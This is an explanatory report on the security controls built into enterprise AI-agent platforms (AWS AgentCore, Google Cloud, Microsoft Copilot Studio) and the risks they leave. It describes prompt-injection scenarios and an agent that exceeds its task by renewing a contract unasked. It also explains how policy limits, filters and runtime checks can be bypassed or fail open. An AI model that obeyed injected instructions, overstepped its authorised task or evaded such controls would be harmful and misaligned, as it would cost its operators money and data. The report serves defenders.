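# AI agents in the enterprise: what built-in platform controls catch and what risks remain

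## What built-in controls and residual risk mean for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools to carry out a task. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent plans a step, takes it, checks the result and adjusts until the task is finished or it needs a person. Companies use agents to process invoices, answer customers and write code, and many run them on platforms from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic or OpenAI. Native controls are the security functions built into these platforms, whether they are on by default or the customer has to switch them on. Residual risk is the harm that is still possible with the controls in place.

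Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and files the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent might notice that it does not know the cap and ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. No programmer wrote that step in advance. This flexibility is the reason to use an agent, but it also makes the agent hard to secure.

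### Harnesses and connectors

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software that connects it to its instructions, its tools and an execution environment, meaning the laptop, server or container where it works. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) adds that the harness maintains the agent's state and lets it resume interrupted work. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for only the instructions and guardrails the model operates under, and counts tools and environment separately. In either sense, a harness does not by itself confine an agent. The environment and the controls around it determine whether the agent can reach the rest of the machine.

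A connector is a link that lets an agent use an outside service, such as a mailbox or a customer database. Connectors often use an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). To act for a particular user, an agent commonly relies on an OAuth grant, the user's permission for one application to act on their behalf in another. The application holds the grant as a token. Someone who steals the token may be able to use it until it expires or is revoked.

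### How an agent differs from an employee and from ordinary software

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security leaders, compares three ways of processing the same invoice. An employee checks the invoice against the purchase order and the vendor record, notices anything odd, and decides whether to pay or to ask someone. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when an invoice falls outside them. An agent can interpret the invoice and related correspondence, and adapt when information is missing.

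Suppose the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The invoice agent notices and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. If the vendor is approved and the amount is within the payment limit, each component lets the payment through. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody authorised the agent to do. An employee would recognise a new commitment and escalate it. Conventional software would stop because its rules do not cover renewals, whereas the agent may infer that the renewal serves its task.

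The example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often agents overstep in this way, but it does isolate the problem well. Access controls usually determine whether an identity may use a system, and the agent here is allowed to use it. The problem is whether the renewal is part of its task. OpenAI recommends limiting an agent's authority to the task at hand and requiring an approval step outside the agent's control for any new commitment.

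Agents are also less predictable than the software security teams are used to. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that a model may follow the rules in one response and break them when given the identical prompt again, and that a single review at launch is not enough. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, goes further and tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Many of the deployments that platform vendors advertise go well beyond that. One of AWS's examples is a finance agent that reviews contracts and initiates payments.

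### Six families of native control

An agent's identity establishes which agent is acting, and its permissions determine what it can access. A calendar assistant should see only the meetings of the person using it. The Australian Signals Directorate cites a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings as a typical case of excessive permission. AWS advises giving every agent its own identity with temporary credentials. An agent that uses a copy of an employee's account probably has far more access than its task requires.

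A content filter, or guardrail, inspects the text that goes into or comes out of a model and blocks what it classifies as unsafe. In a customer-service chat, it might remove a credit card number from a reply before the customer sees it. Filters also look for prompt injection, in which an agent reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. For example, an email might tell the agent to forward recent messages to a stranger. Filters can misclassify text, and Anthropic acknowledges that even its several layers of defence against injection do not guarantee protection.

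A sandbox is an isolated, often temporary environment in which an agent works. An egress control limits the network destinations that this environment can reach. For example, a coding agent might work in a disposable virtual machine that can connect only to the company's approved package library. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), written by Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, calls a list of allowed destinations the strongest control against prompt injection, because an attacker who has taken over an agent still needs somewhere to send the data. The protection depends on which destinations are on the list, since an attacker might send the data through an approved outside email service.

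Human approval requires an agent to get a person's permission before taking certain actions. A user might let an agent read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation. Anthropic reports that when a task involves dozens of actions, users sometimes stop paying attention to the requests, which weakens this control. Its coding product therefore offers a mode in which the user reviews the whole plan once, before the agent carries it out.

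Data protection rules restrict what can be done with particular data. The most common kind, data loss prevention (DLP), blocks labelled or sensitive material from being processed or sent. If the personnel department labels a payroll spreadsheet confidential, a DLP rule can keep an assistant from summarising it or attaching it to an outside email. Such a rule depends on the label being correct. AWS notes that without data classification, an AI system treats all data the same.

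Logging with detection covers what has already happened. The log records each action, and a detection system raises an alert when the pattern looks abnormal, such as when a support agent that normally opens twenty customer records a day opens five thousand overnight. To help an investigator, the log has to distinguish the agent's actions from those of the user it works for. Clinton and colleagues include this distinction in one of the four questions they ask about any proposed agent.

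Platforms design these controls to overlap. In a worked example from AWS, a user's message contains a hidden instruction to reveal credit card numbers. The input filter should catch it. If the filter fails, a permission rule blocks the database query because the agent may read only the product catalogue. If that rule is misconfigured, the output filter should redact the numbers, and monitoring should flag the unusual query. The design is sensible, but AWS gives no measured catch rate for any step. It also assumes that at least one layer can detect that a request is wrong, and most of these layers would let the subscription renewal through.

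### Who is responsible for which control

A built-in control protects a company only if someone, often the customer, has configured it. OpenAI distinguishes agents that an enterprise runs on infrastructure it controls from agents that a provider runs on its own platform.

| | Enterprise runs the agent | Platform runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and harness | Enterprise | Platform, including the separation of one customer from another |
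| The model itself | Model provider, which also processes the data it receives | Platform |
| Credentials | Enterprise | Platform protects those it stores; enterprise limits the access they give |
| Who may use the agent, and with which data and applications | Enterprise | Enterprise |
| Which actions need approval | Enterprise | Enterprise |

The last two rows do not change. A customer who moves an agent onto a provider's platform hands over a good deal of technical work but still decides what the agent may do. Mixed arrangements are also common, and OpenAI notes that a connector the customer manages remains the customer's responsibility even when an agent on a remote platform calls it.

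The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, has tried to divide responsibility more finely. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) describes a prompt injection that gets past a chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting it, and the cloud platform for keeping customers' systems apart. The application developer is responsible for the guardrails and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could access, and planning for incidents. A company that builds its own agent on a rented platform is both developer and deployer, so it is responsible for most of the preventable failures in this example.

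Under the framework, each component should have exactly one accountable party. Its summary matrix does not fully follow this principle, because it marks every layer as both customer-owned and provider-managed for companies running AI on rented infrastructure. The wider field has not settled on a division of responsibility either. The Cloud Security Alliance, another industry body, had already divided 247 control objectives among five roles, but for AI services in general. It released its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) because agents delegate work, keep memory and use tools across organisations in ways that the earlier scheme was not designed for.

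### Reachable surface and blast radius

OpenAI starts with an agent's reachable surface to judge how much damage it could do: the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible after security controls are enforced, or the residual risk of one deployment. OpenAI's narrower measure, the maximum completed effect, is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. "Blast radius" without "effective" is close to this narrower measure and means how much harm an agent can complete before an independent decision or limit stops it.

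An agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies has a broad reachable surface, because it reads sensitive records and prepares messages to outsiders. Requiring a person to approve each message reduces the blast radius. But the agent has still read the records, and approving messages does not prevent disclosure through another route that the company permits. The company cannot undo a disclosure, although it can often restore a changed record from a backup.

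### Three gaps that persist when controls work

Some residual risk comes from missing or broken controls, and the remedy is fairly obvious. Three other gaps recur across very different deployments, and each can persist even when every control works as designed.

Dwell time is the time between the start of unauthorised activity and its discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers the investigations that Google's incident-response firm Mandiant carried out in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and for espionage it was 122 days. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in only 52% of cases. These figures cover intrusions of all kinds, and Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, so they are a baseline for how slowly companies notice intrusions in general. Organisations also needed 67 days on average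 to contain an incident involving an insider, according to a Ponemon Institute finding cited by Clinton.

Good logs do not necessarily shorten these periods. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker compromises a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The audit log is accurate, but it shows a trusted agent doing procurement work, which looks normal to systems that detect unusual behaviour. Agents can also work faster than people can monitor them, so even an alert that arrives within the hour may come after the damage. Logs can also expire before an intrusion is discovered. Mandiant found that intruders using one piece of malware stayed for nearly 400 days, while many companies keep logs for 90 days.

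Approved-tool misuse is harm done through tools and permissions that the organisation has allowed. OWASP (2025), a software-security community, includes tool misuse in its list of the ten main risks for agents. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that has broad write access so that it can install software patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions cover both. A permission check compares an identity and an action with a list of what is allowed, without checking the action's purpose. Narrower permissions would help in this example, but a useful agent must be able to take some actions, and it can take them at the wrong moment or on the wrong record. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together, as when one agent can both read sensitive files and send external email.

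Third-party retention is the keeping of prompts, files, tool data or access tokens by an outside provider. For API customers, OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where reasonably necessary to prevent harm. Some customers can obtain zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering, subject to listed exceptions. Anthropic's *API and data retention* limits this term to certain interfaces and to its coding product under commercial accounts. Anthropic keeps files uploaded through its Files API until the customer deletes them, regardless of the agreement. From autumn 2026, Anthropic is also phasing in an option for customers to hold retained monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control.

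Providers keep this data to detect abuse, make features work and comply with the law. But the customer's permissions, filters and DLP rules do not govern the provider's copy, which a later breach or court order at the provider can expose. Exposed tokens are a more serious problem because they give access to live systems. Kutscher describes attackers who steal keys and tokens from software vendors and use them to enter the systems of those vendors' customers.

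### Six facts for comparing cases

The eight cases range from a cloud provider's controls to a newspaper's lawsuit. Comparing them requires the same six facts about each: the threat, the control that applied, what it caught, what risk remained, how long discovery took, and who could have closed the gap.

In the invoice example, the threat is that the agent exceeds its task, with no attacker involved. The control that applied, the payment limit, would catch an oversized payment but not this one, which leaves the company with a contract it never decided to sign. The company might not discover the contract until someone in finance questions the charge. It could have prevented this by requiring a person to approve any new commitment.

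## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and its Google Cloud counterparts

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a set of AWS services for running agents. It includes a runtime that hosts the agent, an identity service, a gateway between the agent and its tools, and a policy engine that allows or refuses each tool call. The policy engine became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Teams can describe a rule in plain English, and AWS converts it into Cedar, its open-source language for permission rules.

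Suppose a customer tells an online shop's refund agent that a kettle arrived broken and asks for $90 back. The agent looks up the order, accepts the complaint and calls the shop's refund tool. That call can pass through several controls before any money moves, but much of the protection depends on how the shop has configured them.

### One refund, step by step

The customer's message first reaches the runtime, where AWS checks the customer's sign-in token and can turn away anyone without a valid one. The runtime then opens an isolated session to keep each customer's conversation separate. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors*, a repost of an AWS article, describes this sequence for an agent that queries a claims database.

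Within the session, the agent works under its own identity. On AWS, an Identity and Access Management (IAM) role lists the cloud resources that software may use. If the refund agent's role covers only the order database, AWS will block the agent's request to read payroll records, whatever instructions the agent has picked up.

The refund tool sits behind the gateway, which can require callers to prove who they are. AWS policy rules can distinguish users who signed in through OAuth from callers with an IAM identity. For OAuth users, a rule can also use details such as their job role, so a shop could give supervisors a higher refund limit than other staff.

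The policy engine then compares the call with the shop's rules. AWS places this check outside the agent because prompt injection or a model error can lead the agent to break rules written into its instructions. The agent may still attempt a forbidden refund, but the gateway will not forward the request.

A permitted call also needs a credential that the refund system accepts. AgentCore can issue one with limited scope, so the agent does not need a permanent password. In the claims example, an intermediate program replaces the user's token with one that covers only that user's organisation, and the database server runs its query with the narrower credential. The outside service can therefore also refuse the call. A guardrail can inspect the text of the request and the response. AWS's monitoring service, CloudWatch, records the policy decision, which helps investigators but does not block any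 calls.

The table shows what happens at each step if the shop skips the configuration or does it loosely.

| Step | Result of missing or loose configuration |
|---|---|
| Isolated session | Public network mode exposes the runtime directly to the internet |
| Agent's identity | A broad role gives the agent everything the role can reach |
| Gateway | With sign-in set to "none", anyone who can reach the gateway can call its tools |
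| Policy check | Without a policy engine, no rule applies; in log-only mode, the engine records violations but lets them through |
| Outside credential | The agent can do whatever the credential allows |
| Guardrail | No filter reads the text |
| Log | Detailed traces and browser recordings do not exist |

### What the guardrails read

Bedrock Guardrails is AWS's content filter. In AgentCore, a guardrail checks only the field named in a policy rule, not everything the agent sees.

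Jinno (2026) tested this in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* by writing a rule that scanned the user's prompt for violent language. The filter returned a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the gateway refused any request that scored above 0.2. Similar rules can cover tool calls and requests to a model. Another type of rule inspects responses and withholds any that contain, for example, an email address. Jinno tested that rule on the agent's final answer. It could presumably also screen a tool's result, but the company would have to write the rule.

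Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in the delivery notes of an order. A guardrail that checks only the customer's message finds nothing, because that message is harmless. The lookup tool then returns the notes to the agent, which sends them to the model with the rest of the conversation. A rule covering requests to the model might catch the instruction, but only if the shop routes its model traffic through the gateway. An output rule runs after the permitted action has finished, so it can withhold the agent's message about a refund but cannot recover the money.

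Jinno also ran into two practical problems. Output rules need a complete response, so they blocked every answer from an agent that streams its output word by word. An enforcing policy engine also denies anything that no rule permits, so the guardrail rule on its own blocked ordinary requests. Jinno fixed the second problem by adding a rule that permits everything and using the guardrail to block exceptions. That is fine for a test, but a company that did the same in production would lose denial by default and depend on a filter whose results can vary for the same text. The filter let one threat written in Japanese through in one of four attempts.

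### A $100 cap and twenty $90 refunds

A limit on the refund amount does not depend on a filter. The following Cedar rule lets any caller use the refund tool, through one particular gateway, for amounts up to $100:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundDesk___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway-arn"
)
when { context.input.amount <= 100 };
```

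AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* builds a similar rule with a limit of $1,000. In its two test cases, the engine allows a $500 refund and denies a $2,000 refund. Under the $100 rule, the engine would also deny the $500 refund, because no rule permits that amount. The gateway would return an error and the refund system would never receive the call, whether the agent asked for $500 because of an injected instruction, a misread invoice or a persuasive customer.

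Now suppose that the agent issues twenty refunds of $90. One customer may have discovered that it accepts any story, or it may be stuck in a loop, repeating a refund that it wrongly registers as failed. Each request is under $100, and a standard Cedar rule considers only the current request, so all twenty go through and the shop loses $1,800.

The log would contain twenty decisions, each correctly permitted under the rule. Unless the shop monitors the total, it might not notice until someone compares refunds with returned goods at the end of the month. The time companies take to discover misuse that looks legitimate is a larger problem, as the case of Vercel and Context.ai illustrates.

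### Counting across calls

AWS has since added rules that depend on what has already happened in a session (AWS, *Temporal policies*). They can require one action to come before another, limit how often an action occurs, or add up a field such as the refund amount. The shop could forbid any refund that takes the session's total above $300. The total includes the current request, so the agent could issue three $90 refunds, for $270, but the engine would deny a fourth because it would bring the total to $360.

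Temporal rules can also address permissions that are dangerous only in combination. In a healthcare example from AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, an agent may read patient charts and send external notifications. Once it has read a chart, however, it cannot send anything outside for the rest of the session. This is a strong defence against data theft, but it would also block legitimate messages to the patient's family doctor, so the hospital would need another way to send them.

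The new limit has to be a "forbid" rule, because Cedar allows a request when at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. If the shop wrote its $300 limit as a second "permit" rule, the original $100 rule would allow refunds regardless of the new limit.

Policy rules are easy to get wrong, even for AWS. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), another repost of an AWS article, sets out rules for a hypothetical private banking agent. One limits trades to $60,000 per session, and another requires a recent price quote. Both are written as permits, so under the logic in AWS's documentation, a trade with a recent quote would go through even after the agent had used up its $60,000. Another rule is supposed to stop the agent from trading in the wrong client's portfolio, but its code compares only the client's profile number,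 not the portfolio number. A policy engine enforces rules as written, including any mistakes, though these are tutorial examples and a bank would presumably test its rules before using them.

Even a correct limit applies only within one session, and the shop's application decides when a session begins. AWS recommends a new session for each conversation, so someone who opens twenty conversations and gets $90 in each still collects $1,800. The shop could instead give each customer a permanent session ID, which would carry the count across conversations. But a temporal rule can look back only 24 hours, so a customer could still claim $90 a day for twenty days. A fraudster with twenty accounts would also have a separate history for each.

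Whether a hijacked agent could reset its own count depends on what supplies the session ID. When the agent and gateway both run on AgentCore, a signed token carries the ID between them, and the agent cannot alter it. When an application calls the gateway directly, the application's code supplies the ID. The history does not carry over between AWS accounts or regions. A shop that wants a weekly or monthly limit therefore needs to enforce it in the refund system.

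The gateway's rate limits are not a substitute. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* explains that they restrict requests per second or per minute. A $5 refund therefore counts the same as a $90 one, and twenty refunds spread over an afternoon would probably stay below any limit that allowed normal business. By default, the gateway also lets requests through if the rate-limiting service is unavailable. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* tells customers not to rely on these limits alone for security.

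### Checking the rules before they apply

AWS Greenlight, released in preview on December 1, 2026, is partly meant to catch badly written rules. Customers describe their policies in plain language, and Greenlight converts them into formal rules that the gateway can enforce. It then uses automated reasoning, which proves or disproves statements with mathematical logic. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports AWS's claim that a company needs to check each rule only once, because a proof covers every situation, not just the cases someone thought to test. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that Greenlight also looks for gaps and conflicts between rules, and for combinations of access that could lead to an unintended action.

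This could be a real improvement for the refund agent. If the shop has stated that no session may exceed $300, a solver can search for any sequence of calls that breaks the limit, which would expose a misplaced permit rule. The solver cannot help if the shop has not stated a limit.

The proofs also rest on assumptions. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson notes that Greenlight's analysis assumes a tool accurately reports its own actions. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof does not cover the error. A rule written for one spelling of a value also does not cover other spellings. Dickson credits AWS with documenting these limits openly, and adds that mathematics can show a rulebook is consistent without showing that it is the right one.

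### From one shared role to an identity for each workload

AWS's earlier product, Bedrock Agents, had much coarser identity controls. According to the *Agent Control Field Guide* (2026) from Geordie, a vendor of agent security software, a single IAM role governed everything the agent did, including calls to the model, document searches and the functions behind each tool. If the shop had built its refund agent this way and also given it a tool for correcting delivery addresses, the role would have needed to cover both jobs. An attacker who slipped an instruction into a refund request could then have tried to redirect parcels.

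AWS moved the older product, now called Classic, into maintenance mode on July 30, 2026. Customers cannot create new agents on it, but existing ones can run indefinitely, so the single-role design may remain in use for years.

AgentCore gives each workload its own identity and issues credentials for outside services separately. The shop can run refunds and address changes as two agents, so an attacker who takes over one does not gain the other's permissions. This works only if each agent's permissions are narrow. In December 2026 AWS previewed IAM for agents, which is meant to give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) cautions that AWS has not yet explained how this will work with existing roles, and that an agent under a broad role still has all of that role's permissions, whatever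 its identity is called.

Permissions matter even more when an agent writes and runs its own code. AWS's *Why the location of your AI agent is a security decision* points out that the environment around the model carries out each action under its own role. Likewise, code in AgentCore's code interpreter calls AWS services using the role that the customer attached to the interpreter, not the permissions of the employee who asked the question. If that role can read the company's entire accounts archive, an intern's request can produce code that reads it too, unless the company adds a check on who is asking.

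### What Security Hub checks

AWS Security Hub scans a customer's account for risky settings. AWS's *Security Hub CSPM controls for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists seven checks for agents. Four, which AWS rates as high severity, flag runtimes, custom browsers and custom code interpreters that are not on a private network, and gateways that do not require authorisation. The other three, rated medium, flag missing browser recordings, and agent memory or gateways that are not encrypted with customer-managed keys.

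Despite its name, the code interpreter's "sandbox" network mode fails the check because AWS considers it exposed to the internet. AWS's own refund tutorial would also fail because, for simplicity, it creates a gateway with no sign-in, though it tells readers to add sign-in in production.

The more important gap is that none of the seven checks covers whether a gateway has a policy engine, whether the engine enforces its rules or only logs, or whether the refund limit is $100 or $100,000. A shop could pass all seven with no refund limit. Security Hub is useful for finding exposed infrastructure, but a clean result gives very little information about what an agent is allowed to do.

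### Google Cloud's equivalents

Google Cloud also lets customers give an agent its own identity. The older approach is to run it under a service account, a non-human account that several programs may share, which makes it harder to limit one agent or trace its actions. With a separate identity, an administrator can let the refund agent access orders without giving every other program the same access. Google can also tie the agent's access tokens to a certificate in its runtime, so a thief who copies a token cannot simply use it from another machine. That protection covers Google's own services, but a stolen password for an outside payment system would still work. As on AWS, a separate identity also does not narrow permissions that are too broad.

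Model Armor is Google's counterpart to Bedrock Guardrails. It screens prompts and responses for injection attempts, sensitive data and malicious links. Customers choose how sensitive the filters are and whether Model Armor blocks what it finds or only records it. Each filter can process only a limited amount of text. In 2025, Model Armor's integration with Vertex AI, Google's model service, also let requests through unscreened when Model Armor was unreachable, much as AWS's rate limits do. Customers who need every request screened should check how their own integration behaves during an outage.

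VPC Service Controls sets a boundary around a company's Google Cloud projects and blocks requests that cross it, even when the caller has valid credentials. If an attacker hijacks an agent that can read customer files, the boundary can prevent it from copying them to a storage bucket in the attacker's own Google Cloud project. It does not control what the agent does inside the boundary, and it protects only the Google services that support it. Traffic to an outside email or payment provider needs separate network controls. None of these three Google products adds up refunds, so a shop on Google Cloud would have to put its $100 cap and running total somewhere else, most naturally in the refund system.

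### Purpose, and agents that bypass the gateway

On both platforms, the most dependable controls compare structured facts. If a rule caps refunds at $100, AgentCore will always refuse a $500 refund. It will also always refuse a call to a tool that no rule permits, or a caller who fails to sign in. A network boundary is similarly reliable for the destinations it covers. These controls will work just as well against a more capable model, because they do not depend on the model following instructions.

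These controls cannot tell whether a permitted action makes sense. A $90 refund for a broken kettle and a $90 refund for a working one are the same request, with the same tool, caller and amount. Cedar offers little help with the customer's written explanation because it matches text only with simple wildcards, according to AWS's *Limitations*. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges the same problem in the company's open-source toolkit for governing agents, which does not detect made-up content in a call to an allowed tool, or a harmful sequence of calls that are each allowed.

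A company can sometimes replace a question about purpose with a condition that a rule can check. The shop might require a warehouse scan of the returned kettle before any refund, or a supervisor's approval for a customer's second refund in a day. AgentCore's temporal rules support both. The scan delays refunds for honest customers, and the approval takes staff time that the agent was meant to save, so a shop may reasonably accept some fraud on small refunds.

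These controls apply only when the agent's calls go through the gateway. If a developer gives the refund agent a direct key to the payment system, AgentCore's policy engine cannot check those payments. Similarly, Greenlight checks permissions for the runtime and gateway that the customer names, but does not check whether the agent can reach a different gateway. An agent on an employee's laptop may be even harder to control. It inherits the employee's files, credentials and network access, and AWS's controls apply only when it calls something on AWS that enforces them. In December 2026 AWS announced a feature in its Continuum security service that discovers agents running in a customer's environment. KBY Technologies singles this out for administrators because a company cannot give an identity or a budget to an agent it does not know about.

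## Microsoft's agent controls and the Copilot confidential-email fault

Microsoft divides its agent controls among four products. Entra, its identity service, can give an agent its own identity, called an Entra Agent ID. Agent 365 keeps an inventory of a company's agents and lets administrators manage them. Purview handles sensitivity labels and DLP rules. Defender detects attacks and can block an agent's tool call before it runs.

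Suppose a sales department builds an agent that looks up contracts and emails price quotes to customers. The department uses Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents with little or no code. Entra records which agent is acting and which connectors it may use, and Agent 365 shows the IT department that the agent exists. When the agent is about to send a quote, Defender can inspect the request. Purview matters most for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. A data loss prevention (DLP) rule in Purview can keep a confidential contract out of Copilot's answers.

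Microsoft made Agent 365 generally available on May 1, 2026. It can inventory a company's agents, including those on other clouds, although Microsoft still described the synchronisation needed for other clouds as a preview in mid-2026. The inventory helps only if someone acts on it. Simform, a consultancy, gives the example of a finance manager who builds an agent in March and resigns in September. Unless an administrator has set up a workflow to transfer responsibility, the agent keeps running under the former employee's name.

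Agent IDs are available to every Entra customer, but Microsoft charges extra for much of the enforcement. Conditional Access, for example, can refuse an agent a token based on the agent's network location or risk level, but it requires an Agent 365 licence and a paid Entra plan. A company without them can see an agent and switch it off, but cannot set conditions on its access.

### Acting for a user and acting alone

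When a sales representative asks an agent for a contract, the agent can act with her permissions. Microsoft exchanges her sign-in token for one that carries both the agent's identity and her permissions. The agent can then open only what she is allowed to open and has consented to share with it. An agent that sends renewal reminders overnight has no user present, so it uses its own permissions. The security firm Compass Security (2026) also describes agents that sign in through a user account created for them.

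An agent that uses an employee's permissions also gets any that the employee shouldn't have. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) explains that Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but that can be a lot. If someone once shared a folder of redundancy plans with the whole company, few employees would come across it by chance, but Copilot might find it when answering a simple question.

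An agent with its own permissions carries the same risk as AgentCore's code interpreter. If the overnight agent also answers questions, a trainee could use it to learn the terms of contracts that the trainee doesn't have permission to open. The company has to limit both what the agent can access and who can use it.

Stolen credentials are another risk. Entra creates agent identities from a template called a blueprint, which holds the credentials, while each agent identity holds its own permissions. Compass Security therefore warns that stolen blueprint credentials may affect every agent created from that blueprint. Microsoft owns the blueprint for Copilot Studio, and not even the customer's administrators can generate tokens with an agent's identity. A company that builds agents in its own code has to protect its blueprints itself.

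### Permissions for each tool

The person who builds a Copilot Studio agent decides how much of each connector the agent can use. Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* describes two main options: adding a whole connector, which lets the agent perform every operation it offers, or adding only individual actions. If the sales agent needs to check when a colleague is free, the builder should add only the action that reads the calendar, because the whole connector might also let the agent cancel meetings.

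These permissions appear in Entra when the builder publishes the agent. Microsoft's connector platform also checks each of the agent's connector calls against the company's connector policies. Someone who stole the agent's identity could not use these permissions to call Outlook directly. But the permissions control only which operations the agent may perform, so a company that wants a person to confirm each quote has to arrange that separately.

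### Agents outside the controls

Several kinds of agent and tool fall partly or wholly outside these protections.

| Agent or tool | Gap |
|---|---|
| Agents made with Agent Builder, a simpler tool inside Microsoft 365 Copilot | They have no Agent ID |
| Older Copilot Studio agents | Entra treats them as ordinary applications |
| Copilot Studio agents used outside Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting software | Conditional Access does not apply to the agent's identity when it calls connectors |
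| Custom connectors, MCP servers and REST API tools | They do not appear among the agent's permissions in Entra |
| Classic Copilot Studio agents, which follow scripted conversations | The external check before each tool call skips them |

The limitation to Teams is easy to overlook. A company might require agents to meet a certain risk level before they can use a connector, and find that the rule works in Teams. It would have no effect on an agent on the company's public website, where strangers can type whatever they like, so the company has to rely on its connector policies there.

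Older Copilot Studio agents still lack full Entra coverage. Microsoft began creating Agent IDs automatically for new agents on March 18, 2026, but agents created before that date, or by companies that had opted out, kept their old registrations. Republishing one of these agents does not give it an Agent ID, so the customer has to build a new agent, reconnect its data sources and channels, and retire the old one. Simform reports that Agent IDs became mandatory in July 2026, but only for new agents.

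Microsoft advises customers not to rebuild heavily used agents until it offers an automated migration, because rebuilding them by hand could break the workflows that depend on them. The advice is reasonable, but it means a company's most important agents may be the last to get the new controls. In the meantime, the company can at least restrict those agents' connectors.

### One second to judge a tool call

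Copilot Studio can send each proposed tool call to a separate security service, which allows or blocks it. The service can be Defender, another vendor's product or one the company built itself. According to Microsoft, it receives the user's latest message, recent chat history, the outputs of earlier tools, and the identities of the agent and user. It also receives the name of the tool, the proposed inputs and the agent's stated reason for choosing it.

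This is much more context than an AgentCore rule on refund amounts uses. Suppose the sales agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction, then tries to email a contract to an unknown address. A permission check would let the message through, but a service with access to the conversation might detect that the user only asked for a summary. Microsoft says the purpose of checking agents while they run is to let defenders judge whether an action fits the agent's intended use.

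However, the service does not have to use everything it receives. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* explains that its security product analyses only the tool's name and inputs. The product can catch a credit card number in an outgoing email, but it ignores the conversation that would show whether the email made sense. The interface also accepts only a decision to allow or block the entire call, so if a customer sets the product to remove the card number, it reports the number and lets the call through unchanged.

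If the service does not answer within one second, the agent goes ahead by default, as Microsoft states in its announcement of the feature. During an outage at the security provider, agents would therefore keep working without the check, and users would see nothing unusual. An administrator can choose to block requests when the service fails or times out. That would stop the agents during an outage, which may be acceptable for an agent that sends contracts but not for one that answers questions about the canteen. Administrators configure the check separately for each environment, so a company could keep its riskier agents in an environment that blocks requests when the check fails.

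Using an outside provider also creates another copy of sensitive data. Microsoft warns that such a provider may process and store the data outside the customer's region, under its own policies. A company that adds the check to prevent leaks should therefore find out how long the provider keeps the chat histories and tool outputs it receives.

In February 2026, Microsoft's documentation still labelled the connection to external services a preview, and Microsoft does not intend previews for production use. Its later licensing notice is confusing. The notice lists real-time protection for Copilot Studio among the functions customers would lose on July 1, 2026 without an Agent 365 licence, but also states that nothing will change for customers who use that protection through Defender for Cloud Apps. Customers without the licence should test whether the protection still works.

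Defender can also block an attack without alerting the security team. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* explains that Defender shows no alerts for blocked calls unless the customer has connected Microsoft 365 to it. The user learns that Defender blocked the message, but an attacker could keep trying different approaches, unnoticed by the security team, until one worked.

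Agent 365 has a broader version of the check, which inspects user prompts and tool responses as well as tool calls for the agents it manages. But Trent, who writes about Microsoft security, notes that the default rule only records suspicious activity. Customers have to write custom rules to block anything. Microsoft also warned existing customers that their blocking rules would stop working on July 1, 2026 until they redefined them on a new settings page.

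### Labels and DLP rules

A sensitivity label such as "Confidential" does not necessarily stop Copilot from accessing a file or email. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, advises administrators to check what usage rights the label grants and whether a DLP rule covers Copilot. If these are not set correctly, Copilot can summarise a file labelled "Highly Confidential" for anyone with permission to read it. Bertram warns that even with a DLP rule, information can still leak through citations, file titles and documents that users upload with their prompts.

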